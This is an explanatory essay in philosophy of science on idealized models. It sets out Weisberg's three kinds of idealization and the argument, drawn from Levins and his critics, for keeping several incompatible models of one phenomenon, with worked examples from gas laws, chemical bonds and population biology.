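# Multiple-Model Idealization: Using Several Incompatible Models When One Simplified Model Fails

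## What an idealized model is, and three reasons for idealizing

Multiple-model idealization is the practice of describing one phenomenon with several simplified models whose assumptions contradict one another, and keeping them all because each serves a different aim. Chemists do this when they use both valence bond theory and molecular orbital theory to describe the chemical bond, and weather forecasters do it when they run three models of the same atmosphere. The name comes from the philosopher Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), and the idea from the biologist Richard Levins's *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Philosophers of science disagree about whether scientists need several models only until they find a better one, or have a lasting reason to keep them.

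### Models, targets and ways of simplifying

A model is a simplified description, often mathematical, that scientists study in place of the real thing or phenomenon it is meant to describe, which is called its target. A transit map, for example, is a model whose target is a railway network. Its designers leave out streets, hills and the depth of the tunnels. This is abstraction, which means leaving a feature out without saying anything false about it. The designers also straighten curved lines and even out the gaps between stations. On the London Underground, Leicester Square and Covent Garden are about 260 metres apart, while some neighbouring stations at the edge of the network are several kilometres apart, but a reader couldn't tell this from the map. Read as a scale drawing, the map is wrong, and its designers know it. This is idealization, the deliberate use of an assumption known to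 be false of the target. The distortion matters little to passengers, because the map correctly shows the order of the stations and the places to change trains.

As Levins pointed out, everyone knows that neighbouring places on a map are neighbours on the ground, that the colours are arbitrary, and that a microscope would show only the fibres of the paper. There is no such common knowledge about which features of a mathematical model to trust, so a scientist can mistake a by-product of its simplifications for a fact about the system it represents.

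A scientific example comes from Frigg, in *Models and Theories* (2023). A teacher wants to calculate how fast children move on a playground swing. She ignores the blue seat and the pine frame, which is abstraction. She also assumes that the ropes are rigid and weightless, that a child's whole mass sits at one point, and that neither friction nor air resistance slows the swing. These assumptions are idealizations. Newton's laws then give

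d²θ/dt² = −(g/l) sin θ,

where θ is the angle of the ropes from the vertical, g the acceleration due to gravity and l the distance from the axle to the child's centre of mass. The exact solution is awkward to use, so she replaces sin θ with θ, which makes the equation easy to solve. That last step is an approximation, the replacement of one mathematical expression by another that is close enough and easier to handle. At an angle of 22.5 degrees, which is as far as she expects the children to go, the two expressions differ by less than 3 percent.

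Frigg counts the teacher's omission of friction as an idealization and her omission of the seat's colour as an abstraction, because the teacher's model represents forces but not colours. Friction is a force, so leaving it out misdescribes the forces, while leaving out colour doesn't misdescribe anything the model represents. Global climate models left out vegetation until the late 1990s. This was also an idealization, because vegetation affects the carbon in the atmosphere and so the temperatures that these models represent. Philosophers differ in how they use these terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* records the term "Aristotelian idealization" for mentally stripping away irrelevant properties, most of which counts as abstraction in Frigg's sense.

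An idealized model need not stay close to its target. The swing in the teacher's frictionless model never stops, while the real one comes to rest within minutes. Her model predicts the first few swings well, but it can't predict when the child will want another push.

### Accuracy, precision, realism and generality

Philosophers often compare models on four virtues. One is accuracy, which is how closely a model's values or descriptions match what its target is like or how it behaves. A value of 300,000,000 metres per second for the speed of light is 207,542 metres per second too high, but it is accurate enough for most purposes.

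Precision is how finely a model specifies its values, whether or not those values are correct. Frigg's example is a report that London had 594 millimetres of rain in 2015, give or take 5. That is more precise than "between 500 and 700 millimetres", and it would be just as precise if the true figure were 640.

Realism, in Levins's sense, is how faithfully a model represents the structure and causes of its target. He called the mathematician Vito Volterra's predator-prey equations unrealistic because they omit time lags, the physiological state of the animals and the effect of crowding on a species' growth. An unrealistic model can still be accurate. For example, a curve drawn through last year's fish catches may predict this year's catch well without representing anything about fish.

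A model's generality is the number of targets, actual or possible, that it applies to. The teacher's equation applies to any weight swinging through a small angle on a light rope, even on the Moon if she changes the value of g. If she added the measured friction of the schoolyard axle, her model would describe that swing more accurately but apply to fewer others.

### Galilean and minimalist idealization

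By 2007, philosophers had written about idealization for decades without agreeing on an account of it. Weisberg sorted the accounts by the scientist's goal and the justification for the distortion, and arrived at three kinds of idealization.

In Galilean idealization, a scientist distorts a model to make it solvable and intends to remove the distortion later. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall when nothing resists them. He had no vacuum, so he used the set-up with the least resistance available and assumed that bodies in a vacuum would behave in nearly the same way. The justification is practical, because the scientist cannot yet do the full calculation or experiment. Weisberg argued that as computers and mathematical techniques improve, scientists should de-idealize the model by replacing its false assumptions with more accurate ones. The philosopher Ernan McMullin, from whom Weisberg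 took the idea, seems to have asked for less. In *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, Rohwer and Rice (2013) read McMullin as requiring only that scientists could de-idealize the model in a principled way, since that would show the model to be roughly true. Even on this weaker view, they note, the distortion is no longer justified once the calculation becomes feasible.

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, observe that philosophers have distinguished kinds of idealization by whether de-idealization is desirable, but they deny that de-idealizing is as simple as removing the false assumptions. Luo and Chua (2026) argue that the standard account of de-idealization is itself too idealized. Using examples from physics, they describe looser procedures, some carried out within one model, some between models and some by measurement. If they are right, scientists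 can justify trusting a model without ever writing down a fully realistic version of it.

Minimalist idealization produces a single model that keeps only the difference-makers, the factors without which the phenomenon would not have occurred or would have differed in the respect being explained. The philosopher Michael Strevens proposes testing a factor by removing it and checking whether the remaining causes still entail the phenomenon. For example, the usual explanation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, assumes that gas molecules never collide with one another. They do collide, but at low pressure the collisions make no difference to the law's predictions. The false assumption is justified because it improves the explanation. Including the collisions would make the description more complete, but readers could no longer tell which factors mattered. Minimalist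 idealizations should therefore be kept even as computers improve.

### One model, two justifications

The difference between these two kinds lies in the scientist's reasons, and the same model can fall under either. Weisberg's example is the vibration of a covalent bond, in which two atoms hold together by sharing electrons. Chemists commonly treat such a bond as a spring, with an energy of

E = ½k(R − R₀)²,

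where R is the distance between the two nuclei, R₀ the distance at which the bond rests, and k its stiffness. From this a chemist can calculate how fast the atoms vibrate and which infrared light the molecule absorbs. The assumption is false. A bond breaks when the atoms move far enough apart, while the energy of this ideal spring rises for ever. The error is visible in measurements too. Hydrogen chloride absorbs infrared light at about 2,886 waves per centimetre. If its bond were a perfect spring, the next step up, called the first overtone, would lie at exactly twice that figure, 5,772. It lies at about 5,668.

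A Galilean idealizer defends the spring as a shortcut. The full treatment requires the energy of the molecule for every arrangement of its atoms, which takes a lot of computation, and the spring gives usable numbers in the meantime. On this view, the gap of about 2 percent at the overtone is an error to remove once the fuller computation is feasible. A minimalist defends the same equation on the ground that a bond vibrates because a force pulls its atoms back to their resting distance, and that everything else in the full calculation is irrelevant. But a chemist who wants to explain why the overtone falls short of 5,772 has to mention the bond's departure from a perfect spring, because the departure is a difference-maker for that question. Which minimalist model is right therefore depends on what one wants to explain.

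A chemist may also keep the spring model for everyday vibrations and use a second formula for bond breaking. In the second formula, the energy levels off as the atoms separate, so the two contradict each other about the same bond. Keeping both, with no plan to drop either, differs from the two practices described so far.

### Multiple-model idealization

Weisberg defined multiple-model idealization as "building multiple related but incompatible models", where each model makes "distinct claims about the nature and causal structure giving rise to a phenomenon". The models are related because they share a target, and incompatible because their assumptions about it cannot all be true. He added that scientists who work this way do not expect a single best model to emerge. The practice is justified because scientists want several things from their models, and no single model can supply all of them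 to the highest degree.

A practical problem had led Levins to this view. Population geneticists of the 1960s studied how genes spread and ignored the age and density of populations. Population ecologists studied age and density and ignored evolution. Levins wanted to treat both at once, and he considered what he called the "naive, brute force approach", a model with perhaps 100 simultaneous equations that would be faithful to nature in every detail. He gave three reasons against it. Biologists would have to measure hundreds of quantities, some of which would each take a lifetime. The computers of the day could not solve the equations. Even if the equations were solved, the answers would be quotients of sums of products of parameters that "would have no meaning for us".

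The second reason has lost most of its force because computers can now solve systems of that size. Measurement has also improved, but *Mathematical modeling and intuition in microbiology* (2026) still describes living systems as having far more working parts than anyone can feasibly measure, sixty years after Levins wrote. The third reason concerns what people can understand, so computers don't remove it. Levins also held that generality, realism and precision conflict irreconcilably, so each strategy he described gives up one to keep the other two. Weisberg agreed that more computing power would not resolve these conflicts, which he traced to logic, mathematics and the nature of representation. If the conflicts are real, multiple-model idealization, like minimalist idealization, should therefore survive scientific progress.

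Weisberg described the aims behind these kinds of idealization as representational ideals, standards for what to put into a model and how closely it must match the target. The ideal of completeness is to include every property and cause of the target and represent each as exactly as possible. No model achieves this, but it can guide a scientist's next improvement, and it is the ideal behind Galilean idealization. The ideal behind minimalist idealization is to include only the primary causes. A teacher might follow the ideal of simplicity, which is to include as little as possible while still matching the target's behaviour in broad outline. Other ideals give top priority to the exactness of the model's output or to the number of possible targets it covers. Multiple-model idealization has no ideal of its own, because a scientist who holds several of these ideals builds a different model for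 each.

That feature has drawn criticism. The philosopher Angela Potochnik objected that the category is a "dustbin category", so broad that it is uninformative about the idealizations in it. Veit (2019), in *Model Pluralism*, agrees and doubts that multiple-model idealization is a kind of idealization. He also finds Weisberg's definition too narrow, because scientists often build compatible models of one thing to check whether a result holds across them. Potochnik is right that knowing a chemist keeps two models does not tell us what is false in either, and each may contain Galilean or minimalist distortions. But the label does explain why the chemist does not choose between them.

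Rohwer and Rice doubt that three kinds of idealization are enough. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, a model of animal conflict in which each animal in an infinite, asexual population either fights until injured or backs down. Biologists use it to show that natural selection acting on individuals could produce restraint in fighting, without selection for the good of the species. One model is enough for that purpose, removing its distortions would not help, and it is not meant to capture the difference-makers of any particular population. The example suggests that Weisberg's scheme does not cover every idealized model. It does not weaken the case for using several models, which concerns scientists who do have a target and want more than one thing from their models of it.

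That case has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A single idealized model can fail. One simplified model of a phenomenon may not do everything that scientists want of it.
2. The virtues of models conflict. Beyond some point, a gain in one virtue costs something in another, so no amount of work on the one model would satisfy every aim. Without this premise, several models would only be a stopgap.
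3. Incompatible models can each serve. Models whose assumptions cannot all be true of the target can still each be good for some aim.
4. Comparison shows what matters. By setting the models side by side, scientists can separate the features of the target that produce a result from those that are irrelevant to it, and from the effects of the simplifying assumptions.
5. The set gives understanding. Together, the models explain more about the target than any one of them does alone.

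Scientists can therefore have good reason to keep several incompatible models of the same thing, even after computers and measurements improve.

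## How a single simplified model fails, and what can be done about it

The case for using several models starts from the claim that one model can fail. Understanding such failures first requires understanding why many models with false assumptions succeed.

### How a false model can explain

Strevens's account of this success rests on his removal test, in which a factor is a difference-maker if the phenomenon no longer follows without it. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, illustrates the test with a prince who breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it. The prince threw the ball from a certain spot at a certain speed, nothing got in its way, the jar stood in its path, and gravity pulled on the ball with a certain strength. Together these facts entail that the jar breaks. Removing a fact means leaving it open rather than denying it. If gravity is removed, the ball isn't assumed to be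 weightless, but gravity could have any strength, including one so strong that the ball drops at the prince's feet. The remaining facts no longer guarantee a broken jar, so gravity made a difference.

Whether a factor makes a difference depends on how finely one describes the event. In another of Strevens's examples, poisoned wine kills a sultan, and a heavy courtier's gravity slightly alters the paths of the molecules involved. The courtier makes a difference to exactly how the sultan dies, but not to whether he dies.

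In his book *Depth* (2008), Strevens turned the test into a theory of explanation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. One starts with a derivation of the event from everything that physically influenced it. One then deletes every premise the derivation doesn't need and weakens the others as far as possible, for example by replacing the ball's exact speed with "fast enough to break the jar". What remains is the explanation. An idealized model adds false statements to it, but these do no harm because they concern only factors that make no difference to the event. They can even be informative, because a scientist who sets a factor to zero and still derives the event has shown that the factor doesn't matter.

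Philosophers often test this account on the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T its absolute temperature and R a constant. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, set out how physicists derive the law from the assumption that molecules do not interact. The derivation begins with a sum over all the states the gas can be in,

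Z = Σ e^(−E/kT),

where E is the energy of a state and k is Boltzmann's constant. If the N molecules do not interact, this sum splits into a product of N equal factors, one for each molecule. A molecule in a box twice as large has twice as many places to be, so each factor is proportional to the volume. This gives

Z = Vᴺ f(T)ᴺ / N!,

where f(T) depends only on temperature. The pressure is kT multiplied by the rate at which the logarithm of Z changes with volume. The only part of that logarithm that contains V is N ln V, so P = NkT/V. Since Nk equals nR, this is the ideal gas law.

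Real molecules interact, and without some interaction a gas would never settle into equilibrium and have a definite temperature. Including the interactions replaces Vᴺ with a complicated sum over the positions of all the molecules. But when a gas is hot and thin, its molecules are mostly far apart, and their interactions barely affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. On Strevens's account, the false premise that molecules don't interact is therefore as harmless as leaving out collisions in the explanation of Boyle's law.

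### Carbon dioxide under pressure

In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected two of the false assumptions, that molecules take up no space and that they do not attract one another. His equation is

P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V²,

where b stands for the space that a mole of molecules takes up and a for the strength of their attraction. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.59 L² atm/mol² and b about 0.0427 L/mol. The table compares the two equations for one mole at 300 K (27 °C).

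| Volume (litres) | Ideal gas law (atm) | Van der Waals equation (atm) | Excess of the ideal figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 4.92 | 4.82 | 2% |
| 1 | 24.6 | 22.1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 246 | 71 | about 250% |

In one litre, the space that the molecules take up raises the pressure by 1.1 atm, and their attraction lowers it by 3.6 atm. In 24.6 litres, both corrections are below 0.01 atm. In a tenth of a litre, carbon dioxide at this temperature has partly turned to liquid, which the ideal gas law doesn't allow for. The van der Waals figures are also approximate, since the equation treats molecules as hard, featureless spheres, but they match real gases better than the ideal gas law does.

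The ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation can agree closely even when the factors that the ideal gas law neglects are relevant. At 1,025 K, one mole in one litre has a pressure of 84.1 atm by the ideal gas law and 84.3 atm by the van der Waals equation. The molecules' own volume adds 3.8 atm and their attraction subtracts 3.6 atm, so the errors from neglecting them nearly cancel. Because each factor makes a difference to the pressure, Strevens could not count neglecting either one as harmless.

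### Four ways to fail

Applying the ideal gas law to the litre of carbon dioxide at 300 K takes the model outside its range. The law is still a good model of thin gases, but it leaves out factors that begin to matter at this density.

A model can also fail because it distorts a factor that makes a difference to the answer. Suppose a student asks why carbon dioxide turns to liquid when compressed at room temperature. Attraction between the molecules holds the liquid together, but the model behind the ideal gas law leaves this attraction out. Restricting the model to a narrower range of pressures won't help, because an ideal gas doesn't turn to liquid at any pressure.

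Some classes of phenomena have no single set of difference-makers. A rock can shatter a window, and so can a sonic boom. Strevens holds that an explanation may group causes together only if they are close to one another in terms of fundamental physics, a condition he calls cohesion. Rocks and sonic booms don't meet this condition, so no single causal model explains broken windows in general. A harder case is the predator-prey equations of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, which biologists apply to pairs of species as different as lions and zebras or spiders and flies. Strevens allows scientists to treat some mechanism as background, which he calls a framework, and explain the rest, but he considers the result shallower than an explanation that includes the mechanism. Angela Potochnik objects that the scientists who use the equations seem content with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy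 suggests that it is natural to want to know why such different causes produce the same pattern. On any of these views, an ecologist who wants to know why a particular lion population is shrinking needs more than the general equations.

Finally, someone may use one model for two different aims. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, give the example of a stick figure, which is good enough for studying how a person's arms and legs swing in walking but useless for studying facial expressions. The stick figure is equally accurate in both cases, but the researcher wants to know different things.

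The gas law has a similar example. Besides the derivation from non-interacting molecules, physicists can obtain the law from the virial expansion,

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …,

in which B accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for interactions among triplets, and so on. When the volume is very large, all these terms nearly vanish and the ideal gas law remains. Doyle and colleagues compare the two derivations. The simple one takes less calculation and shows more clearly that interactions are irrelevant in a thin gas. The virial expansion shows more clearly why they are irrelevant. Neither derivation is better for both purposes, although whether such aims conflict in principle is a further question.

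### Can a model be split into true and false parts?

Strevens's account requires that scientists can tell the true parts of a model from the false ones. Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, argues that they often can't. He finds three assumptions behind accounts like Strevens's. The target divides into factors that matter to the phenomenon and factors that don't. The model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts, each with its own contribution. And in a successful model, the accurate parts match the factors that matter, while the inaccurate parts distort only the rest. Rice leaves the assumption about the target alone and attacks the other two. His argument against dividing the model runs as follows:

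1. If the accurate and inaccurate parts made separate contributions, scientists could in principle remove or replace the false assumptions and leave the contribution of the accurate parts intact.
2. In many of the best scientific models, the false assumptions are what allow scientists to use the mathematics on which the model rests.
3. Without that mathematics, the supposedly accurate parts cannot make their contribution.
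4. So, in many of the best models, the contributions of the accurate and inaccurate parts cannot be separated.

Rice supports the second premise with the ideal gas law. He lists six idealizing assumptions, including that the molecules take up no space, exert no forces on one another, have statistically independent velocities and obey Newtonian mechanics. Physicists rely on such assumptions to show that the velocities follow a bell curve. Rice argues that nobody can say what the law would look like without these assumptions.

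For two of the assumptions, however, the van der Waals equation provides an answer. Luo and Chua point out that it turns into the ideal gas law as a and b approach zero, so physicists can tell when the simpler law is safe to use. Doyle and colleagues note that the derivation works whether physicists treat a single molecule classically or quantum-mechanically, as long as two molecules are very unlikely to occupy the same state. The bell curve doesn't depend on the absence of forces either, because in a classical gas at equilibrium the energy of attraction depends on the molecules' positions and not on their speeds. The speeds therefore follow the same distribution with or without attraction, and the gas law only weakly supports the second premise.

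In an endnote, Rice grants that removing the idealizations may yield a modified model, but says his point is how far the distortions spread through the model, not whether scientists can eliminate them. Strevens can reply that he is asking a different question, whether the false claims concern anything that makes a difference to the phenomenon. A physicist can find that out from a second derivation, even if the first one fails without its false premises. The reply is convincing for gases because the second derivation exists. Where scientists lack a less idealized model for comparison, Strevens can only say that one should be possible.

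Phase transitions, such as the boiling of a liquid, seem to be a better case for Rice. In the standard theory, a sharp transition occurs only in a system with infinitely many particles, so physicists use an infinite system to explain a finite one. But Luo and Chua cite recent work that accounts for phase transitions using a large but finite number of particles.

Rice also argues that even when a model's true and false parts can be separated, the false parts often distort difference-makers. His example is the Hardy-Weinberg model in genetics. If a gene comes in two variants with shares p and q, the model gives the shares of the three possible combinations in all later generations as p², 2pq and q². With p at 60 percent, these are 36, 48 and 16 percent. Biologists derive this result by assuming an infinitely large population that mates at random, without mutation, migration or selection. Rice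 argues that each of these assumptions misdescribes something that affects how most real populations evolve.

Strevens's point about the poisoned sultan suggests a reply, which is that whether chance makes a difference depends on how precisely one describes the result. In one generation, chance alone typically shifts a share of 60 percent by about 3.5 percentage points in a population of 100, and by about 0.035 points in a population of a million. Chance makes a difference to the exact share in both populations. But if the question is why the share stays at about 60 percent from one generation to the next, chance makes no difference in the larger population, and the assumption of an infinite population is harmless. Over thousands of generations the small shifts can add up, and then the reply fails.

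The reply works less well for models of optimal behaviour. A biologist may calculate how an animal should balance finding food against avoiding predators, and assume that natural selection has produced this balance. In such models the population is infinite, offspring are perfect copies of their parents and selection takes no time. Rice argues that the models still explain the animals' behaviour, because they show how the balance would change if food or predators became scarcer. He justifies them by universality, the physicists' term for systems with very different parts showing the same large-scale behaviour. Fluids and magnets, for example, behave alike near certain critical temperatures. If the model population and the real one are alike in this way, a biologist can learn from the model how the real animals' behaviour depends on food and predators, even though the model misrepresents how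 selection works.

Strevens could say that the only difference-maker here is that some process favours the better balance, whatever its details. But if the processes differ greatly physically, his cohesion condition prevents him from grouping them, and he has to put them in a framework. Rice's argument is strongest here. It shows that a model can be justified without sorting its true parts from its false ones, though it doesn't show that the sorting fails for most models.

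### Repairing the model

One response to a failed model is to de-idealize it. Van der Waals did this by adding only two constants, but Knuuttila and Morgan show with examples from economics that it is often much harder. The omitted factors may be numerous and may depend on one another, so adding them changes the existing parts of the model. Factors that are negligible individually may matter together. Adding detail can also make the mathematics harder. For example, a well-known model of saving has two generations, workers who save and retired people who spend. Adding a third generation of children would make the model more realistic but harder to work with.

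Sometimes the concept itself needs rebuilding. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described an economic man with perfect knowledge and foresight. Making this man uncertain about the future would take more than one adjustment, because Knight distinguished risk, to which people can attach probabilities, from genuine uncertainty, to which they can't. Knight later saw that a man who knows everything needs no intelligence and resembles a slot machine. As Knuuttila and Morgan point out, an economist who wanted to de-idealize him would have to add the ability to reason.

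Repairing a model can also produce several models instead of one better one. In the nineteenth century, economists adapted the diagram of supply and demand to markets with few buyers and sellers, such as racehorses, and to goods that spoil, such as fish. Each version fits its own kind of market but not all markets. When economists applied the diagram to labour, they had to introduce the idea of voluntary unemployment, which holds that people without jobs have chosen leisure.

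Scientists never had a full description of the target to return to, so Luo and Chua require them to show only that the idealized model is close enough, for the purpose at hand, to something more realistic, which may itself be idealized. For example, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld added it in 1916 and could then account for the fine splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines. His model agrees with Bohr's when the electron moves much more slowly than light, which shows when Bohr's neglect of relativity was harmless. Sommerfeld's model was also idealized, since it treated the proton as having no internal structure.

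Some models have no adjustable quantity that connects them to a more realistic version. For these, Luo and Chua suggest checking whether the same feature appears in a different kind of model. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. Physicists long suspected that the symmetry produced the singularities. From 1965, Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved theorems showing that singularities occur even without perfect symmetry, provided that a region forms in which gravity focuses even outgoing light inwards. Later mathematical work showed that such regions form under quite general conditions. The theorems define a singularity as a path that comes to an end, not as infinite curvature, so the check depends on treating the two definitions as versions of one idea.

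Scientists can also compare a model's predictions with measurements over time. If the errors stay about the same size across many settings, they know how far to trust the model. If successive refinements shrink the errors, that is evidence for the refinements. Luo and Chua accept that some philosophers will not call this de-idealizing. They also hold that scientists need not switch to the more realistic model after a successful check. A physicist may keep using the ideal gas law and use the van der Waals equation, which is incompatible with it, to tell when the law is no longer accurate enough.

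### Narrowing the range, changing the aim, or using several models

Narrowing the model's range is usually the easiest response. A chemist who can accept an error of about 1 percent in the pressure of carbon dioxide at 300 K can keep the ideal gas law for volumes above 10 litres per mole. She gives up some generality, and she still can't use the law to answer questions about condensation.

Another response is to change the aim. Doyle and colleagues describe a model that treats liquid helium as a gas of non-interacting quantum particles and predicts a change of state at 3.3 K. The real liquid becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction, at 2.17 K, so the predicted temperature is about 50 percent too high. The model is poor for calculating the temperature, but it does predict that there is such a transition. Changing the aim is reasonable when the new question is worth answering in its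 own right, but it is an evasion if the scientist still needs the temperature.

Using several models is better than repairing one when the repair would serve one aim but spoil the model for another. Suppose a chemist could get the exact pressure of any gas instantly from a computer. She would stop using the ideal gas law to work out the pressure in a cylinder, but she would still use it to teach students why halving the volume of a thin gas doubles its pressure. That relation would be hard to see among the details of the exact calculation. Several models also make sense when a class of phenomena has no common set of difference-makers, as with the markets for fish and racehorses.

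When the models serve the same aim in the same cases, keeping several of them usually only postpones a repair. The many equations relating the pressure, volume and temperature of gases are a debatable example. Chemists often use the Redlich-Kwong equation for gases above their critical temperature, where no pressure will turn them to liquid, and they have another equation with eight constants fitted to measurements. Doyle and colleagues point out that scientists keep devising such equations even though they can already derive the virial expansion, which they can make as precise as they like by adding terms. They conclude that the equations are not just steps towards a single best one. But the later terms of the expansion are hard to calculate, and a few terms are not enough for very dense gases. Convenience could therefore explain the variety just as well. If so, faster and better calculation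 would remove the need for many of these equations.

Until then, a second model with different simplifications can be a useful check, since a result on which both agree is less likely to come from either one's false assumptions. But suppose an engineer has to choose a cylinder to hold one mole of carbon dioxide in a tenth of a litre at 300 K. The ideal gas law gives a pressure of 246 atm, while the van der Waals equation gives 71 atm. Her only aim is to choose the right cylinder, so she needs to find out what the pressure actually is.

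## Whether accuracy, precision and generality conflict

A scientist who wants several virtues from a model may have a reason to use more than one model if those virtues conflict. Levins thought that generality, realism and precision conflict. His critics replied that logic does not require them to, and the debate since then has been about what kind of conflict he meant.

### Three strategies in population biology

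Levins rejected the model of about 100 equations because biologists could not measure its parameters, solve it or understand the solution. They had to simplify, and he held that the right simplification depends on the state of the science as well as on the target. J. B. S. Haldane, Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, the founders of population genetics, assumed a constant environment although they knew that environments change. They were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection on a gene varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effects lie between those of constant selection at either value, so including the variation would only have complicated the answer. By the 1960s biologists wanted to know how varied environments shape species, so they could no longer assume a constant environment.

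Levins described three strategies that biologists had adopted to handle the conflict between generality, realism and precision. One was to give up generality. C. S. Holling, who studied small mammals that prey on the European pine sawfly, and Kenneth Watt, who modelled the yield of fisheries, kept only the factors relevant to the short-term behaviour of the animals they studied. They measured these factors fairly accurately, solved the equations by computer and obtained precise predictions for those particular situations.

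Others, such as E. H. Kerner, who came from physics, and the biologist Egbert Leigh, gave up realism. They worked with Volterra's predator-prey equations, which are unrealistic but give exact results for very many species. They hoped that the equations would be like the physicist's frictionless systems. Many of the false assumptions might cancel out, small departures from realism might cause only small errors, and differences between nature and the equations would suggest what to add next.

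Levins and the ecologist Robert MacArthur gave up precision. Their models, many of them graphs, specify only whether a quantity rises or falls or which way a curve bends, without an exact equation. Their predictions were comparisons, for example between tropical and temperate species or between islands and mainlands. Even these flexible models contain artificial assumptions, so Levins wanted several of them to yield the same result before he relied on it.

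### Does anything force the choice?

Levins had not formally defined the three virtues. In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) defined one model as more general than another if it applies to more real-world systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more independent variables known to have an effect. A model is precise if it predicts single values (point predictions) rather than ranges.

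On these definitions, a scientist can sometimes improve a model in one respect without losing anything in another. Orzack and Sober compared two equations for the growth of a population,

dN/dt = rN and dN/dt = rN + αN²,

where N is the number of animals, r their rate of growth and α the effect of crowding, normally negative. The longer equation covers every population that the shorter one covers, because α can be zero, and it also covers populations that crowding slows down. It is therefore more general. It is more realistic too, since it includes one more factor that matters. Once an ecologist fills in the numbers, both equations give point predictions. If 100 animals grow at r = 0.5 per year, the shorter equation predicts 14,841 animals after ten years. With α at −0.0005, the longer one predicts 943, close to the limit of 1,000 at which growth stops. Orzack and Sober concluded that when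 one model is a special case of another, all three virtues can be at their highest together. They did notice that an equation becomes less general once someone fills in its numbers, but they considered this trivial.

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that he had never denied that accuracy, precision and generality could increase together. If a change makes a model worse in all three respects, undoing it improves all three. He claimed that no model has the most of all three. He drew a graph with one virtue on each axis, where each point was a model available at a given time. Almost any change to a poor model, near the origin, improves it on both axes. Further out, such improvements become smaller and rarer, and at the outer edge a modeller can gain on one axis only by losing on the other. This would not hold if the models filled a rectangle, because the model at the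 far corner would be best on both axes. Levins thought that anyone who believed population biology was like this should have to show it. He asked why anyone would ever stop adding terms to a model if doing so always improved it in every respect.

The graph shows how Orzack and Sober's example and Levins's claim can both be correct, but it doesn't prove the claim. Levins drew the edge as a curve without deriving its shape from anything about models. He also plotted the models available at one time, so the edge could move outwards as methods improve.

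Levins also disputed the example. To a mathematician, zero is a number like any other, but a biologist who includes crowding has to look for it and perhaps run experiments to exclude it. Any negative α, however small, makes a qualitative difference. With r at 0.5 and α at −0.000001, a population levels off at 500,000, whereas with α at zero it grows forever. Levins concluded that the absence of crowding is not a special kind of crowding, and that adding predators that catch nothing to an equation does not make it more general in any biological sense. This seems too strong. Starting from 100 animals, the two populations differ by only about 3 percent after ten years, so for a ten-year forecast the equation without crowding is a limiting case of the other in practice as well as in mathematics.

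His criticism of the definition of realism is more convincing. A model of plant growth may contain a single variable for nutrients. If a biologist replaces it with variables for zinc and magnesium, the model has more variables but misrepresents what plants need, because it now leaves out nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. A model can also be made more realistic without new variables, though Levins thought this usually required a sacrifice elsewhere. A biologist can add a link between existing variables, for instance when abundant plants attract the predators of the animals that eat them, but the model then fits fewer cases. Relaxing an assumption, such as perfect symmetry, makes a model more general but less precise, while restricting its range makes it more precise but less general. For example, bacteriologists apply dN/dt = rN only to the phase in which a colony grows without hindrance.

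Levins added that realism depends on the question, so nobody can rank models by realism without specifying a question. This weakens his graph, because a model's place on it can change with the question. His examples show that modellers regularly give up one virtue to gain another, but not that they must.

Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, defended Levins while conceding Orzack and Sober's point about logic. Orzack and Sober had examined the formal properties of models, but Levins's thesis was about people with severely limited abilities building models of very complex systems. A being with unlimited time and memory might not need his three strategies. Plutynski also seeks a middle ground, and argues that Levins's views on strategy hold in evolutionary genetics too.

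Odenbaugh's reading protects Levins from the counterexample, but it implies that the conflict lasts only as long as the limits that cause it. The limit on human understanding is the least likely to ease. Levins wrote of "a mind that can only cope with few variables at a time".

### Precision against generality

In *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building* (2009), John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg looked for conflicts that would remain even without such human limits. They distinguished three types of trade-off:

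- In a strict trade-off, any increase in one virtue reduces the other.
- In an increase trade-off, scientists cannot increase both virtues at once, though one may rise while the other stays the same.
- In a Levins trade-off, scientists cannot have both virtues at their maximum, though they may be able to increase both up to a point.

All three are stronger than what they called simple attenuation, where a gain in one virtue only makes the other harder to achieve.

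They also distinguished two kinds of generality. Actual generality is the number of real targets to which a model applies, and possible generality is the number of logically possible ones. Scientists value possible generality because knowing what could happen helps them explain what does. Elliott-Graves, in *What are General Models About?*, uses the example of the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two groups live on a checkerboard and people move if too few of their neighbours are like them. The board becomes segregated even when everyone would be content if 30 percent of their neighbours were like them. Schelling did not base the model on any particular city, so its actual generality is low. But the result holds for many rules of movement and sizes of neighbourhood, so its possible generality is high.

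Matthewson and Weisberg's argument that precision conflicts with generality is easiest to follow for a description that gives each parameter a range of values:

1. One description is more precise than another if its ranges lie inside the other's ranges.
2. A target fits a description if its own values fall within the ranges.
3. Every target that fits the more precise description therefore also fits the less precise one.
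4. So making a description more precise never adds a target, whether actual or possible.
5. For every value that the narrower range excludes, there is a possible target with that value. Greater precision therefore always loses some possible targets.

Precision and possible generality trade off strictly. Making a model more precise narrows the range of values it allows. The old and new ranges both contain infinitely many possible values, but the new one lies wholly inside the old one. Precision and actual generality have only an increase trade-off, because the excluded values may belong to no real target.

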